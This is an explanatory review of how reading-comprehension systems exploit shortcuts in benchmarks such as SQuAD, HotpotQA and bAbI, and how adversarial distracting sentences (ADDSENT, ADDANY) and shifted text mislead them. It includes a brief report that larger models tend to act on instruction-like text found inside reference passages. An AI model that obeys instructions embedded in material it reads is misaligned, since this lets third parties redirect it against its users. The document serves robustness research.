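The system did slightly better on CBT verbs and prepositions without the 20 sentences of story than with them. This is unsurprising for prepositions, since anyone who knows English can often fill the gap in "she sat ___ the chair", much as they could judge SPR's hypotheses without a premise. The result still matters to anyone who uses the test to measure how well a system follows a story.

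On Who-did-What, by contrast, a system that was not given the question got more than half of the answers right. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it had memorised facts about particular people. The dataset already excluded questions that simple strategies could solve, such as choosing the name that occurs most often.

On bAbI, the results varied by task. Passage-only systems scored 50% or more on 14 of the 20 tasks, and on task 20 they matched the full system at 100%. On task 18, the question alone gave 91%, compared with 93% for the passage and question together. On task 1, however, the full system scored 100%, while the passage alone gave 53% and the question alone 18%. On task 3, the score was higher without the question (60%) than with it (39%). The full system had evidently failed to learn that task, so its score was a poor standard of comparison.

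The shortcut largely failed on CNN and SQuAD, which Kaushik and Lipton praise as better constructed than the rest. CNN only partly deserves this praise, because a system could still answer 38.3% of its questions correctly from the passage alone. An article contains about 26 names on average, so random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. Perhaps a highlight usually concerns the main person in the story, whom a system can identify without reading the highlight.

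A system given only the question scores an F1 of 4.0% on SQuAD, which is no better than random guessing. FastQA had shown a year earlier that matching answer types and words works well on SQuAD. The two results are compatible because this matching needs both the question and the passage. It takes the answer type from the question and the candidate answers from the passage, then compares the words in the two.

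### Shuffled passages and shortened questions

Kaushik and Lipton trained new systems on the altered items, which shows what information is left in them. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, instead trained BERT separately on five datasets of complete items and tested it on altered ones. They shuffled the sentences of the passage or cut the question to its first half, its first word or nothing. The table gives the F1 scores.

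| Dataset | Complete | Shuffled sentences | Half the question | First word | No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6% | 70.5% | 36.4% | 22.8% | 49.5% |
| TriviaQA | 58.7% | 38.7% | 45.8% | 31.8% | 30.4% |
| Natural Questions | 73.5% | 64.5% | 61.4% | 50.3% | 32.7% |
| QuAC | 33.3% | 32.4% | 25.2% | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| NewsQA | 60.1% | 48.2% | 43.6% | 26.3% | 13.4% |

On Natural Questions, which consists of questions that people typed into Google, BERT scored 50.3% when it saw only a question word like "who" or "when", about two thirds of its usual score. A program without BERT that returned the first person for "who", the first date for "when" and so on reached 35.9%. Much of this dataset therefore requires little more than recognising the type of answer.

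On SQuAD 2.0, BERT did better with no question (49.5%) than with half of one. This is because it often returned nothing when it had no question, which earned full credit on the dataset's unanswerable items. The 49.5% is therefore little evidence of whether it could guess the real answers.

When Sen and Saffari shuffled the order of sentences in each passage, BERT kept 93% of its score on SQuAD 2.0, and they conclude that it did not need to understand the passage's structure. But most SQuAD answers depend on a single sentence, and the shuffling left each sentence intact. A person could also answer many of the questions from a shuffled passage, so the result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems. On TriviaQA, where passages average more than 700 words, BERT's F1 fell by 20 points.

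In another experiment, they replaced answers in the training data with random stretches of the same passage. With half of the answers replaced, BERT's F1 on answerable SQuAD questions fell only from 78.5% to 73.9%, and with 90% replaced it was still 32.1%. They take this as a sign that some questions are trivial. Another possible explanation is that the random answers had no consistent pattern for the model to learn, while the remaining 10% still included thousands of correct answers. F1 on TriviaQA fell to zero under the same treatment, so the two datasets differ, but the experiment does not show why.

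They also tested negation by changing questions like "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader" and counting how often BERT still gave the original answer. On Natural Questions it nearly always did, with an F1 of 68.9% against the original answers. On SQuAD 2.0 the F1 was only 2.0%, the best of the five results, but this probably reflects an annotation artefact rather than an understanding of negation. In SQuAD 2.0's training set, 85% of questions with "n't" and 89% of those with "never" are unanswerable, so BERT could have learned to return nothing whenever it saw one of these words.

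### Two-paragraph questions answered from one

Some researchers hoped to prevent simple word matching by using questions that require information from two places. For *HotpotQA* (2018), crowdworkers wrote questions about two Wikipedia paragraphs, which the system receives along with eight others on similar subjects. The paper reports that most questions in a sample of 100 were judged to require at least one fact from each of the two paragraphs.

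Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a version of BERT that cannot combine information from different paragraphs. It processes each of the ten paragraphs separately, producing an answer and an estimate of the probability that the paragraph contains no answer. Its final answer is the one from the paragraph where this probability is lowest. The system scored an F1 of 67.1% on the development set, while the best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 69.8% on the test set.

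In one of their examples, the question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. One paragraph says that the reserve, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, protects bonobos, and another gives "pygmy chimpanzee" as an earlier name for the bonobo. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a system can find the answer there without using the information about the reserve.

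To find out how common such questions are, Min and colleagues examined 100 "bridge" questions, in which one paragraph identifies the thing that the other describes. Only 27 required both paragraphs. Another 35 were like the bonobo question, with only one candidate of the right type in the ten paragraphs. Part of the question was enough to identify the answer in 26 cases. Another 8 questions had never needed two paragraphs, and 4 had faulty or ambiguous answers.

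People also scored nearly as well without the paragraph that links the question to the answer. Graduate students in language processing answered 200 bridge questions with an F1 of 87.4% when they had all ten paragraphs, and a different group without the linking paragraph reached 82.1%. This is strong evidence that the questions do not require two paragraphs, but it does not show how a system that receives both will use them.

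The shortcut helped much less on questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first. On comparison questions that clearly needed both paragraphs, the one-paragraph system scored 54.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Pugaliya and colleagues also found that both the need to combine facts and the irrelevant sentences contributed to HotpotQA's difficulty.

Replacing the eight extra paragraphs did not solve the problem. Min and colleagues chose new ones that their system mistook for the source of the answer, and its F1 fell from 67.1% to 46.8%. Retraining it on questions with similar paragraphs raised its F1 to 60.1%. Most of the drop had come from the paragraphs being unfamiliar, and the system adapted to them without learning to combine paragraphs. *MuSiQue* (2021) instead builds its questions by linking simpler ones, so that the answer to one is part of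 the next.

### What a failed partial-input test leaves open

A dataset may still be flawed even if a system fails when part of each item is removed. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) uses constructed datasets to show why.

For the first dataset, they made three copies of each SNLI item, gave each copy a different one of the three possible labels, and replaced its premise with that label. One copy might have the premise "Entailment" and the hypothesis "Animals are outdoors". A system given only the hypothesis can do no better than guess, because the same sentence appears with all three labels. If it is also given the premise, it only has to copy it, so the full task is extremely easy.

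A premise-only test would catch this trick, so they designed one that neither test can detect. They put one code word in the premise (A, C or E) and another in the hypothesis (B, D or F). Each combination stands for a label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
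| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so all three labels are equally likely for someone who knows only that the premise contains A, or only that the hypothesis contains B. Knowing both code words determines the label. If the dataset contains only these nine combinations, both partial-input tests give 33.3%, while a system that memorises the table gets 100% without knowing any English.

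Such a dataset would not be written by accident, so Feng and colleagues looked for a milder case in the real SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 88.3% with both sentences. When they added only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, BERT scored 74.6%. This 4.5-point gain is 15% of the 29.9% of items that the hypothesis-only system got wrong. In one newly solved item, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". The correct label is contradiction, and similar training items describe children smiling at a camera.

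Feng and colleagues consider the added noun an artefact because it is useless to a person. That is debatable, since people usually smile for a camera, and someone forced to guess might use that fact. The example still proves their point about the test, because a hypothesis-only system could not have found the pattern. SQuAD's type-and-word rule also depends on both parts of the item, and it is more important because it works on a large share of the dataset.

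A low score on such a test can also result from a weakness in the system being tested. Kaushik and Lipton's question-only version of SQuAD replaced each passage with random words that included the answers to all the questions about it. A person who saw "when" in the question and a single date among the random words would have chosen the date. The system Kaushik and Lipton tested scored no better than chance, so it apparently did not learn even this simple match.

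### From trained readers to current models

The reading systems in these experiments date from 2016 to 2020, and researchers trained each of them on thousands of items from the dataset in question. Their scores should not be used to judge current models. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) notes that most of the work it covers concerns systems of BERT's generation, and leaves large language models to future research. The later section on memorised test items describes deleted-word tests on models from 2026.

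More recent work also tests how systems use their input, not only whether it contains a cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) uses altered versions of an item to study whether a system that sees the whole item ignores part of it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It moves one cue within the record of the agent's actions but leaves the error where it was, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

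Repeating Kaushik and Lipton's question-only test with a model from 2025 or 2026 would measure something different. In 2018, a system that answered a SQuAD question without the passage had to be using a cue in the question. A current model was probably trained on the Wikipedia article that the passage came from, and may have memorized when St. Kazimierz Church was under construction.

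## Misleading sentences and unfamiliar text

Researchers can delete part of an item to see what a system can do with a cue alone, or keep the whole item and add text that makes the cue point to a wrong answer. Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the Super Bowl 50 paragraph, in which John Elway is the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. An ensemble of BiDAF systems, which combines the predictions of several copies, answered "John Elway" before the addition and "Jeff Dean" after it.

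The new sentence is about a different man, number and event, so the right answer is still John Elway. Such a distracting sentence resembles an answer to the question but does not answer it.

### Adversarial accuracy

Jia and Liang call a procedure that alters test items an adversary. A system's adversarial accuracy is its average score on the altered items:

Adv(f) = (1/N) × Σ v(A(item, f), f)

Here f is the system, N is the number of items, A(item, f) is the altered item, and v is the F1 score of the system's answer to that item. A can depend on f, so the sentences used with the same question may differ between systems.

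Altered items must be valid, meaning that a person would still judge the reference answer correct, and they must stay close to the originals. If an added sentence actually answered the question, a system could lose points for reading it correctly. Jia and Liang put their sentences at the end of the paragraph because a sentence in the middle might separate a pronoun from the person it refers to, and readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic.

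The idea came from image recognition, where tiny changes to the pixels can make a system relabel a picture that looks the same to a person. Such a system is oversensitive, because it reacts to a change that does not matter. Jia and Liang were looking for overly stable systems, which miss a change that does matter. An overly stable system treats "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as though it were about Tesla in 1880.

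*Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (Zhou, Huang and Zhu, 2019) illustrates how one system can be both overly stable and oversensitive. According to its example passage, New York has been America's largest city since the 1790s, and Philadelphia was the most populous in the 1780s. A system is overly stable if it still answers "New York" when the question is about the 1780s, and oversensitive if it switches to "Philadelphia" when "1790s" in the question is replaced with "the nineties of the 18th century".

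### How ADDSENT writes a sentence

The main adversary, ADDSENT, has four steps. One of its questions is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question, so that a statement based on it cannot answer the original. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from a dictionary database, and names and numbers with words that occur in similar contexts. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If the program finds nothing to change, it leaves the item alone.
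2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a list with one fake answer for each of 26 types. Here it picks "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the changed question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers separately correct the statement, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the real answer. ADDSENT tries each remaining version on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

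ADDONESENT is a simpler variant that adds one of the approved sentences at random, without consulting the system.

ADDANY doesn't require its text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them one position at a time. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word from the question, and keeps whichever lowers the system's expected F1 the most. The result is gibberish containing many of the question's words. ADDANY may need thousands of queries for one question, and it requires access to the probability that the system assigns to each possible answer. A variant, ADDCOMMON, uses the same search without the question's words.

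### Systems and people on the altered passages

Jia and Liang ran ADDSENT and ADDONESENT on sixteen published systems, using 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. They ran the two gibberish adversaries on four of the systems, two versions each of BiDAF and Match-LSTM. The table gives average F1.

| Passages | Sixteen systems | Four systems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% | 75.7% | 92.6% |
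| ADDONESENT | 46.6% | 43.4% | 89.2% |
| ADDSENT | 36.4% | 31.3% | 79.5% |
| ADDCOMMON | not tested | 46.1% | not tested |
| ADDANY | not tested | 6.7% | not tested |

No system scored above 46.6% under ADDSENT. When one of the four main systems went from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures to check whether the added sentences were valid. Only one of the sentences could count as an answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

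Word matching explains much of the effect of distracting sentences. The BiDAF ensemble was more likely to stay correct after one was added if the question shared an exact phrase with the original paragraph. The two shared a four-word phrase in 41.5% of the cases where the ensemble stayed correct and in 21.0% of those where it failed. It also did better on short questions, probably because changing one word of a short question leaves few others for the distracting sentence to match.

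People's score under ADDSENT makes them look more easily misled than they were. Each question had up to five altered versions, a different group of three people answered each version, and only the worst result counted. If each group has a 5% chance of getting a question wrong for ordinary reasons, such as haste, the chance that at least one of five groups gets it wrong is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even if everyone ignores the added sentence. When people went from right to wrong, they took their answer from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases. ADDONESENT avoids this problem by using a single version of each question. On that test, people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen systems lost about 29.

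The 6.7% under ADDANY is the most dramatic figure, but it is weaker evidence about reading systems in general because the gibberish transferred poorly between systems. Gibberish chosen to mislead the single BiDAF system reduced its F1 to 4.8%, but the single Match-LSTM system still scored 58.4% on the same passages. ADDSENT's sentences transferred much better. Match-LSTM scored 32.7% with sentences chosen against BiDAF and 27.3% with sentences chosen against itself.

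### Training on altered passages

An obvious remedy is to include distracting sentences in the training data. Jia and Liang generated one for each SQuAD training question, skipping the expensive crowdworker step, and trained BiDAF on the original and altered passages together. BiDAF's F1 on ADDSENT rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, while its score on ordinary passages hardly changed.

They then made two small changes to the test, moving the distracting sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and using a new list of fake answers, so that a fake person was now "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained system's F1 fell to 39.2%, compared with 34.3% for a system trained without distracting sentences. The retrained system had apparently learned another shortcut, ignoring the last sentence and rejecting a few familiar names.

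Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested position and fake answers separately. They trained a stronger descendant of BiDAF, with altered passages making up 20% of the training data. One version of the training data followed ADDSENT. Another put the misleading sentence in a random place and drew each fake answer from all the SQuAD answers of the same type. The table gives F1 by the sentence's position in the test passages.

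| Training data | No added sentence | End | Beginning | Random place | Beginning, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7% | 42.5% | 41.5% | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| With ADDSENT passages | 83.8% | 79.6% | 52.0% | 59.0% | 46.9% |
| With varied passages | 83.5% | 77.0% | 77.5% | 76.0% | 77.1% |

Position was the more important cue. A system trained with the misleading sentence always at the beginning scored 79.8% when the test also put it there and 60.2% when the test put it at the end. Training with a fixed set of fake answers lowered the score much less, by about three points on a test with new ones, provided that the sentence's position varied during training.

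Wang and Bansal also marked each word in the question or passage that had a synonym or antonym in the other. In a system trained on ordinary SQuAD, the marks raised F1 under ADDSENT by only two points, to 44.6%, even though ADDSENT relies partly on antonyms. A system can usually ignore antonyms and still answer correctly on ordinary passages, so this training did little to teach it to use the marks. A system with both the marks and varied training passages reached 78.9%. But every test in this experiment used sentences made by ADDSENT's rules, so the high scores may not carry over to other kinds of misleading text.

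Later systems did better on ADDSENT without special training. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested two sizes of ELECTRA. The smaller model's exact-match score fell from 78.2% on SQuAD to 54.0% on ADDSENT, and the larger model's fell from 85.5% to 68.9%. They report that further training cut the gap between the larger model's two scores to less than one point. However, the additional training used 10,570 ordinary SQuAD questions, exactly the size of the development set, so they may have trained the model on the questions they used to test it.

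### New passages from Wikipedia, news, Reddit and Amazon

ADDSENT's passages are artificial. An encyclopedia paragraph about Super Bowl 50 would not end with a player in the "Champ Bowl", and a reader can normally assume that every sentence in a paragraph belongs there. The test is still useful for separating systems that match words from systems that check who did what, because ordinary passages seldom separate them. But a score of 36.4% is a poor guide to how well a system would answer questions about newspaper articles.

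Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated SQuAD's procedure for collecting questions, with the same interface, instructions and time limits, on four kinds of text: other Wikipedia articles from the same period, New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They collected between 7,900 and 10,100 questions for each source, then tested more than 100 systems from SQuAD's public ranking, exactly as the developers had submitted them.

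For the human baseline, the graduate students and postdocs on the team practised on 500 questions, then answered about 1,000 from each set. They scored 95.1% F1 on the original SQuAD questions, above the crowdworkers' 91.2%. The table shows how much F1 fell on the new sets.

| Source of the passages | Average drop, systems | Drop, people |
|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 1.5 points | 2.7 points |
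| New York Times | 3.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Reddit | 14.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 points | 3.0 points |

Miller and colleagues found no sign on the new Wikipedia questions that some of the apparent progress on the leaderboard was a lucky fit to the original test questions. This was a common suspicion, because developers had submitted systems to the same hidden test set for years and kept what worked. If it were right, the latest systems would have improved on the old questions but not on new ones. XLNet, the top system, scored 2.7 points lower on the new questions than on the old ones, the same drop as for people.

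This rules out one explanation for the high scores but not shortcuts, because crowdworkers wrote the new questions from the same instructions and probably left the same artefacts in them.

The larger drops on Reddit and Amazon text are harder to interpret. The questions were only slightly harder for people. Miller and colleagues checked whether the new sets had more difficult types of answer, sentence structure or reasoning, or longer passages, and none of these explained much. Differences in answer type, for example, would account for two or three of the 14 points lost on Reddit. The experiment does not show whether the systems relied on cues that are less reliable outside Wikipedia or simply had trouble with informal language.

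Progress on SQuAD was partly real, since each additional point on SQuAD went with about 1.4 more points on the Amazon reviews. A version of BiDAF fell from 77.2% on SQuAD to 56.2% on the Amazon reviews, while a variant of XLNet fell only from 94.9% to 85.7%. Systems with higher SQuAD scores also tended to do better under ADDSENT, but less predictably. SQuAD scores accounted for 73% of the variation between systems under ADDSENT and 89% on the Amazon reviews.

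More varied training data helped some systems. Miller and colleagues also tested entries from a 2019 competition, which were trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. On the Reddit and Amazon questions, the best entry, Delphi, beat every system trained on SQuAD alone. Many of the others were no more robust than those systems, and all the entries remained well below the human scores.

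### From one reading dataset to another

Miller and colleagues changed only the source of the passages. Sen and Saffari trained BERT on each of their five reading datasets and tested it on the other four, so almost everything differed between training and testing. The table gives F1, with the training set on the left and the test set along the top.

| | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
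|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQuAD 2.0** | 75.6% | 46.7% | 48.7% | 20.2% | 41.1% |
| **TriviaQA** | 49.8% | 58.7% | 42.1% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| **Natural Questions** | 53.5% | 46.3% | 73.5% | 21.6% | 24.7% |
| **QuAC** | 39.4% | 33.1% | 33.8% | 33.3% | 13.8% |
| **NewsQA** | 52.1% | 38.4% | 41.7% | 20.4% | 60.1% |

On every test set, the version of BERT trained on that dataset did best, by a wide margin. The version trained on SQuAD lost 27 points on questions that people had typed into Google, more than would be expected if it had learned to read. But some of the drop between datasets comes from differences in answer length rather than poor reading. Answers average 14 words in QuAC and two in TriviaQA, so a model that has learned to give short answers will lose F1 on QuAC even when it finds the right place in the text. The unanswerable questions may also have inflated the scores of about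 50% on SQuAD 2.0.

Word matching did carry over. Sen and Saffari calculated the share of each question's words that also occurred in the passage. When the share was high, more of the five systems found the answers to answerable questions, but fewer correctly identified unanswerable ones.

### Irrelevant and misleading text in current models

Current language models handle plainly irrelevant text much better than the systems of 2017 handled distracting sentences, but text that looks like evidence can still mislead them badly. The newer experiments use different questions and different kinds of added text, so their numbers are not directly comparable with Jia and Liang's.

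Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 21,000 characters of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of them. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it rose by 0.3 points.

Although average accuracy was stable, accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others. Zhang and colleagues collected 20 answers to each question with the added text and 20 without, and corrected for the variation that would occur anyway. On the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions where accuracy dropped most, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by an average of 10 points, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, by 26. On the most affected tenth of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell by an average of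 53 points, though its overall accuracy fell by only 3. The affected questions differed from model to model. A model was more likely to change its answer if it had been unsure at first, but its uncertainty did not predict whether the change would be for better or worse.

Gibberish contains no competing answer, so it is a weak test of the fault that ADDSENT exposed. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared random documents with misleading text that a language model wrote for each question. The table gives scores on two tests whose questions draw on several documents.

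| Model | Test | Nothing added | Random document | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MuSiQue | 87.3% | 85.0% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MultihopRAG | 84.0% | 81.0% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MuSiQue | 80.0% | 69.0% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MultihopRAG | 70.0% | 41.0% | 63.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | MuSiQue | 85.0% | 74.0% | 64.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | MultihopRAG | 77.0% | 74.0% | 72.4% |

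Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, lost about 50 points on both tests with misleading text and only two or three with a random document. But DeepSeek-R1 lost far more to random documents on MultihopRAG, and Gemini lost less than two points to misleading text on SealQA, a third test of this kind. It also matters whether a person would still give the original answer after reading the added text. Lee and colleagues filtered out text that helped with the question, but this does not ensure that the original answer remains correct, as Jia and Liang required. Some of Gemini's errors may therefore be reasonable responses to a passage that contradicts itself.

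Medical questions show a similar difference between misleading and merely irrelevant text. *EXCISE* (2026) uses exam questions about patients, each with a distracting sentence in the case description. Blocking a model's access to that sentence changed its answers on 31–42% of the questions. Blocking a sentence that was borrowed from another question and shared no words with the answer options changed only 10–14% of answers, little more than blocking an ordinary sentence of the case (8–10%).

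Added text seems to do most harm when a model cannot easily tell which part the question is about. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) tested five small open models (4 to 14 billion parameters) on problems surrounded by similar ones. Accuracy fell on arithmetic problems when the neighbouring problems had the same topic but needed a different operation. It did not fall on chains of statements about named things, because the names in the question identified the right chain. In 2017, a different name often did not stop a model from being misled. In 75 of the 100 BiDAF failures that Jia and Liang examined, the distracting sentence had a changed name.

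Adding an irrelevant sentence to a prompt can make a language model less likely to answer correctly. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *The Intrusion Pathway*, using five older open models, from GPT-2 XL to Qwen2.5-7B. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, which it then converts into a probability. In their example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score of "Berlin" by 1.1. If the other scores stayed the same, this would cut the odds of "Berlin" by two-thirds. They traced part of the effect to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. These heads attended partly to the irrelevant sentence and supported the right answer less. Blocking about ten of them, roughly 1% of a model's heads, from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy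 across four tasks.

Larger models can be easier to distract. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports that when a reference passage contained text resembling an instruction, larger models were more likely than smaller ones to treat that text as something they had to act on instead of as material to read.

Longer reasoning has mixed effects. Zhang and colleagues found that it partly reduced the instability caused by gibberish, but Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer about questions with added text. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, which may explain some of that fall. The kind of text probably matters too. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) added remarks on unrelated subjects, such as cognitive biases, to simple counting questions and found no significant decline in accuracy with longer reasoning.

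Some errors of earlier models also persist in newer ones when a passage is changed in natural ways. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) applied such changes to SQuAD and found that errors made by BERT-type models carried over to large language models to a significant extent.

Current models can also be oversensitive. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC, in ways that should not affect the answer. The most harmful kind of word-level change, such as typos or misplaced spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. Rewording the questions lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. These figures use the worst variant on each benchmark, so a typical typo does less damage. On MMLU, a widely used test of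 general knowledge, typos alone lowered Claude's score by about two points.

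## Harder reading tests built in response

Adding a distracting sentence to a SQuAD passage can expose a shortcut, but word matching could still answer the same question without that sentence. From 2018 on, several groups wrote new reading questions meant to defeat word matching.

### Questions without an answer

Every SQuAD 1.1 paragraph contains the answer to its questions, so a system only had to choose the phrase that seemed most related to the question, without checking whether the text supported that choice. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) removed this guarantee by adding 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. The combined dataset is SQuAD 2.0.

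An unanswerable question is easy to recognise if it shares few words with the paragraph, or if it asks for a date and the paragraph has none. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore required each new question to be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph does not give. A system that looks for the name of a law near "1937" will find the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

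Each worker received a whole article and had seven minutes per paragraph to write up to five unanswerable questions. The workers also saw the existing SQuAD questions, which encouraged them to write similar ones. Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 of the new questions and found that 21 had a swapped name, number or date, 20 used an antonym, 9 added or removed a negation, and 7 were actually answerable.

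In SQuAD 2.0, a system may abstain by returning nothing. Under both exact match and F1, abstaining scores 1 on an unanswerable question and 0 on an answerable one, and any answer to an unanswerable question scores 0. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested systems that estimate the probability that a question has no answer and abstain when that probability exceeds a threshold chosen on the development set.

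Under this scoring, the baseline becomes 48.9%, the score of a program that always abstains, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable. A program that never abstains would get only about 44%, even with an F1 of 85.8% on the answerable questions.

The strongest system in the study, DocQA with ELMo (a pretrained language model released shortly before BERT), scored 85.8% on SQuAD 1.1. When trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0, the same design scored 66.3%, compared with 89.5% for people. The gap between system and people grew from 5.4 to 23.2 points. Some of that growth may reflect a better human baseline, which used a majority vote over about five answers per question instead of single workers' answers. But most of it comes from the system, whose score fell by almost 20 points.

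Unanswerable questions made by a program were much easier than those written by workers. With questions altered by rules like those of ADDSENT, the system scored 89.6% on a development set of the same kind, and with questions borrowed from other paragraphs of the same article it scored 83.0%. On the workers' questions it scored 67.6%. About half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions, from systems and people alike, were exactly the phrase that the question writer had marked as a plausible answer.

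It took less than ten months for a system to pass the human score on the new test. The first entries in Stanford's ranking date from 30 May 2018. The best entry from September of that year had an F1 of 77.1%, and Google's BERT reached 83.1% in November. On 20 March 2019, a group of BERT systems from a Chinese laboratory run by the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK passed the human score on both measures, though by only 0.02 points on F1. The highest F1 in the ranking as of May 2024 was 93.2%, from June 2021.

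### Cues that mark an unanswerable question

Most of this progress came with improved pretrained models, which may simply have been better at reading comprehension. But the unanswerable questions also had artefacts. Sen and Saffari found one, a negation cue that is strong but rare. If only about 9% of unanswerable questions involve a negation, a system that abstained on all of those would still have to recognise the other 91% without that cue.

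Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, trained BERT to predict from a question alone whether it had an answer. On SQuAD 2.0 it was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for always predicting the most common label. Asai and Choi were surprised that the figure was so low, because it was above 70% for Natural Questions and TyDi QA, whose questions come from people who did not know the answer. However, always predicting the most common label is also more accurate on those two datasets. BERT's gain over this baseline is about 13 points on SQuAD 2.0, 14 on Natural Questions and 12 on TyDi QA, so the wording of the questions is about equally informative in all three.

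However, the clues are more suspect on SQuAD 2.0, where writers were asked to invent questions, than on Natural Questions. Many of the unanswerable Natural Questions items that BERT recognised were too vague to answer or were not really questions, which a reader should notice too.

A leading system given both the passage and the question could tell whether a SQuAD 2.0 question had an answer 94.1% of the time. Asai and Choi suggest that many of the unanswerable questions are easy to spot with the passage, because their writers were imitating a confused questioner. In *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (2018), Mark Yatskar sorted unanswerable questions into types. One type, "entity salad", combines names from the passage or made-up names into a nonsensical question that no passage could answer. He found more variety in SQuAD 2.0 than in CoQA or QuAC, but noted that people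 who hadn't read the passage would be unlikely to think of some of its questions.

Another common type of unanswerable question changes one detail from the passage. In an example from Rajpurkar and colleagues, the passage gives a projection of sea level from a "Third Assessment Report", and the question asks about the fourth. A system can abstain correctly by detecting that "fourth" is missing from the passage. Checking for a missing word is part of reading, but it requires less than following an argument, and it fails when a question uses different words for the same thing. Sen and Saffari's results fit this explanation, since systems were worse at recognising unanswerable questions that shared many words with the passage.

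The most useful evidence on what systems learned comes from adding distracting sentences to the passages again. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) trained three models on either version of SQuAD and tested them on answerable questions, with and without an added distracting sentence like those in ADDONESENT. The table gives the F1 scores for one of the models, RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text.

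| RoBERTa trained on | Original passages | With a distracting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 91.5% | 70.5% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 84.8% | 58.0% |
| SQuAD 2.0, not allowed to abstain | 91.4% | 75.1% |

The distracting sentence made the SQuAD 1.1 version of RoBERTa switch from a right answer to a wrong one on 24.5% of the questions. The SQuAD 2.0 version did this on only 8.0%, but on another 20.5% it switched from a right answer to none. The unanswerable questions therefore made RoBERTa seem less robust overall, even though it switched to wrong answers less often. In one example, the SQuAD 1.1 version answered "Dartford", which came from the added sentence, while the SQuAD 2.0 version switched from the correct answer, "Nevada", to no answer.

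When Tran and colleagues made the second version answer every question, it scored 4.6 points higher than the first on the altered passages. For SpanBERT, another of the three models, the difference was 7.2 points. Training on SQuAD 2.0 had therefore taught the models something about detecting false answers. This advantage is hard to use in practice, though, because users must already know that a question has an answer before they can forbid the system to abstain.

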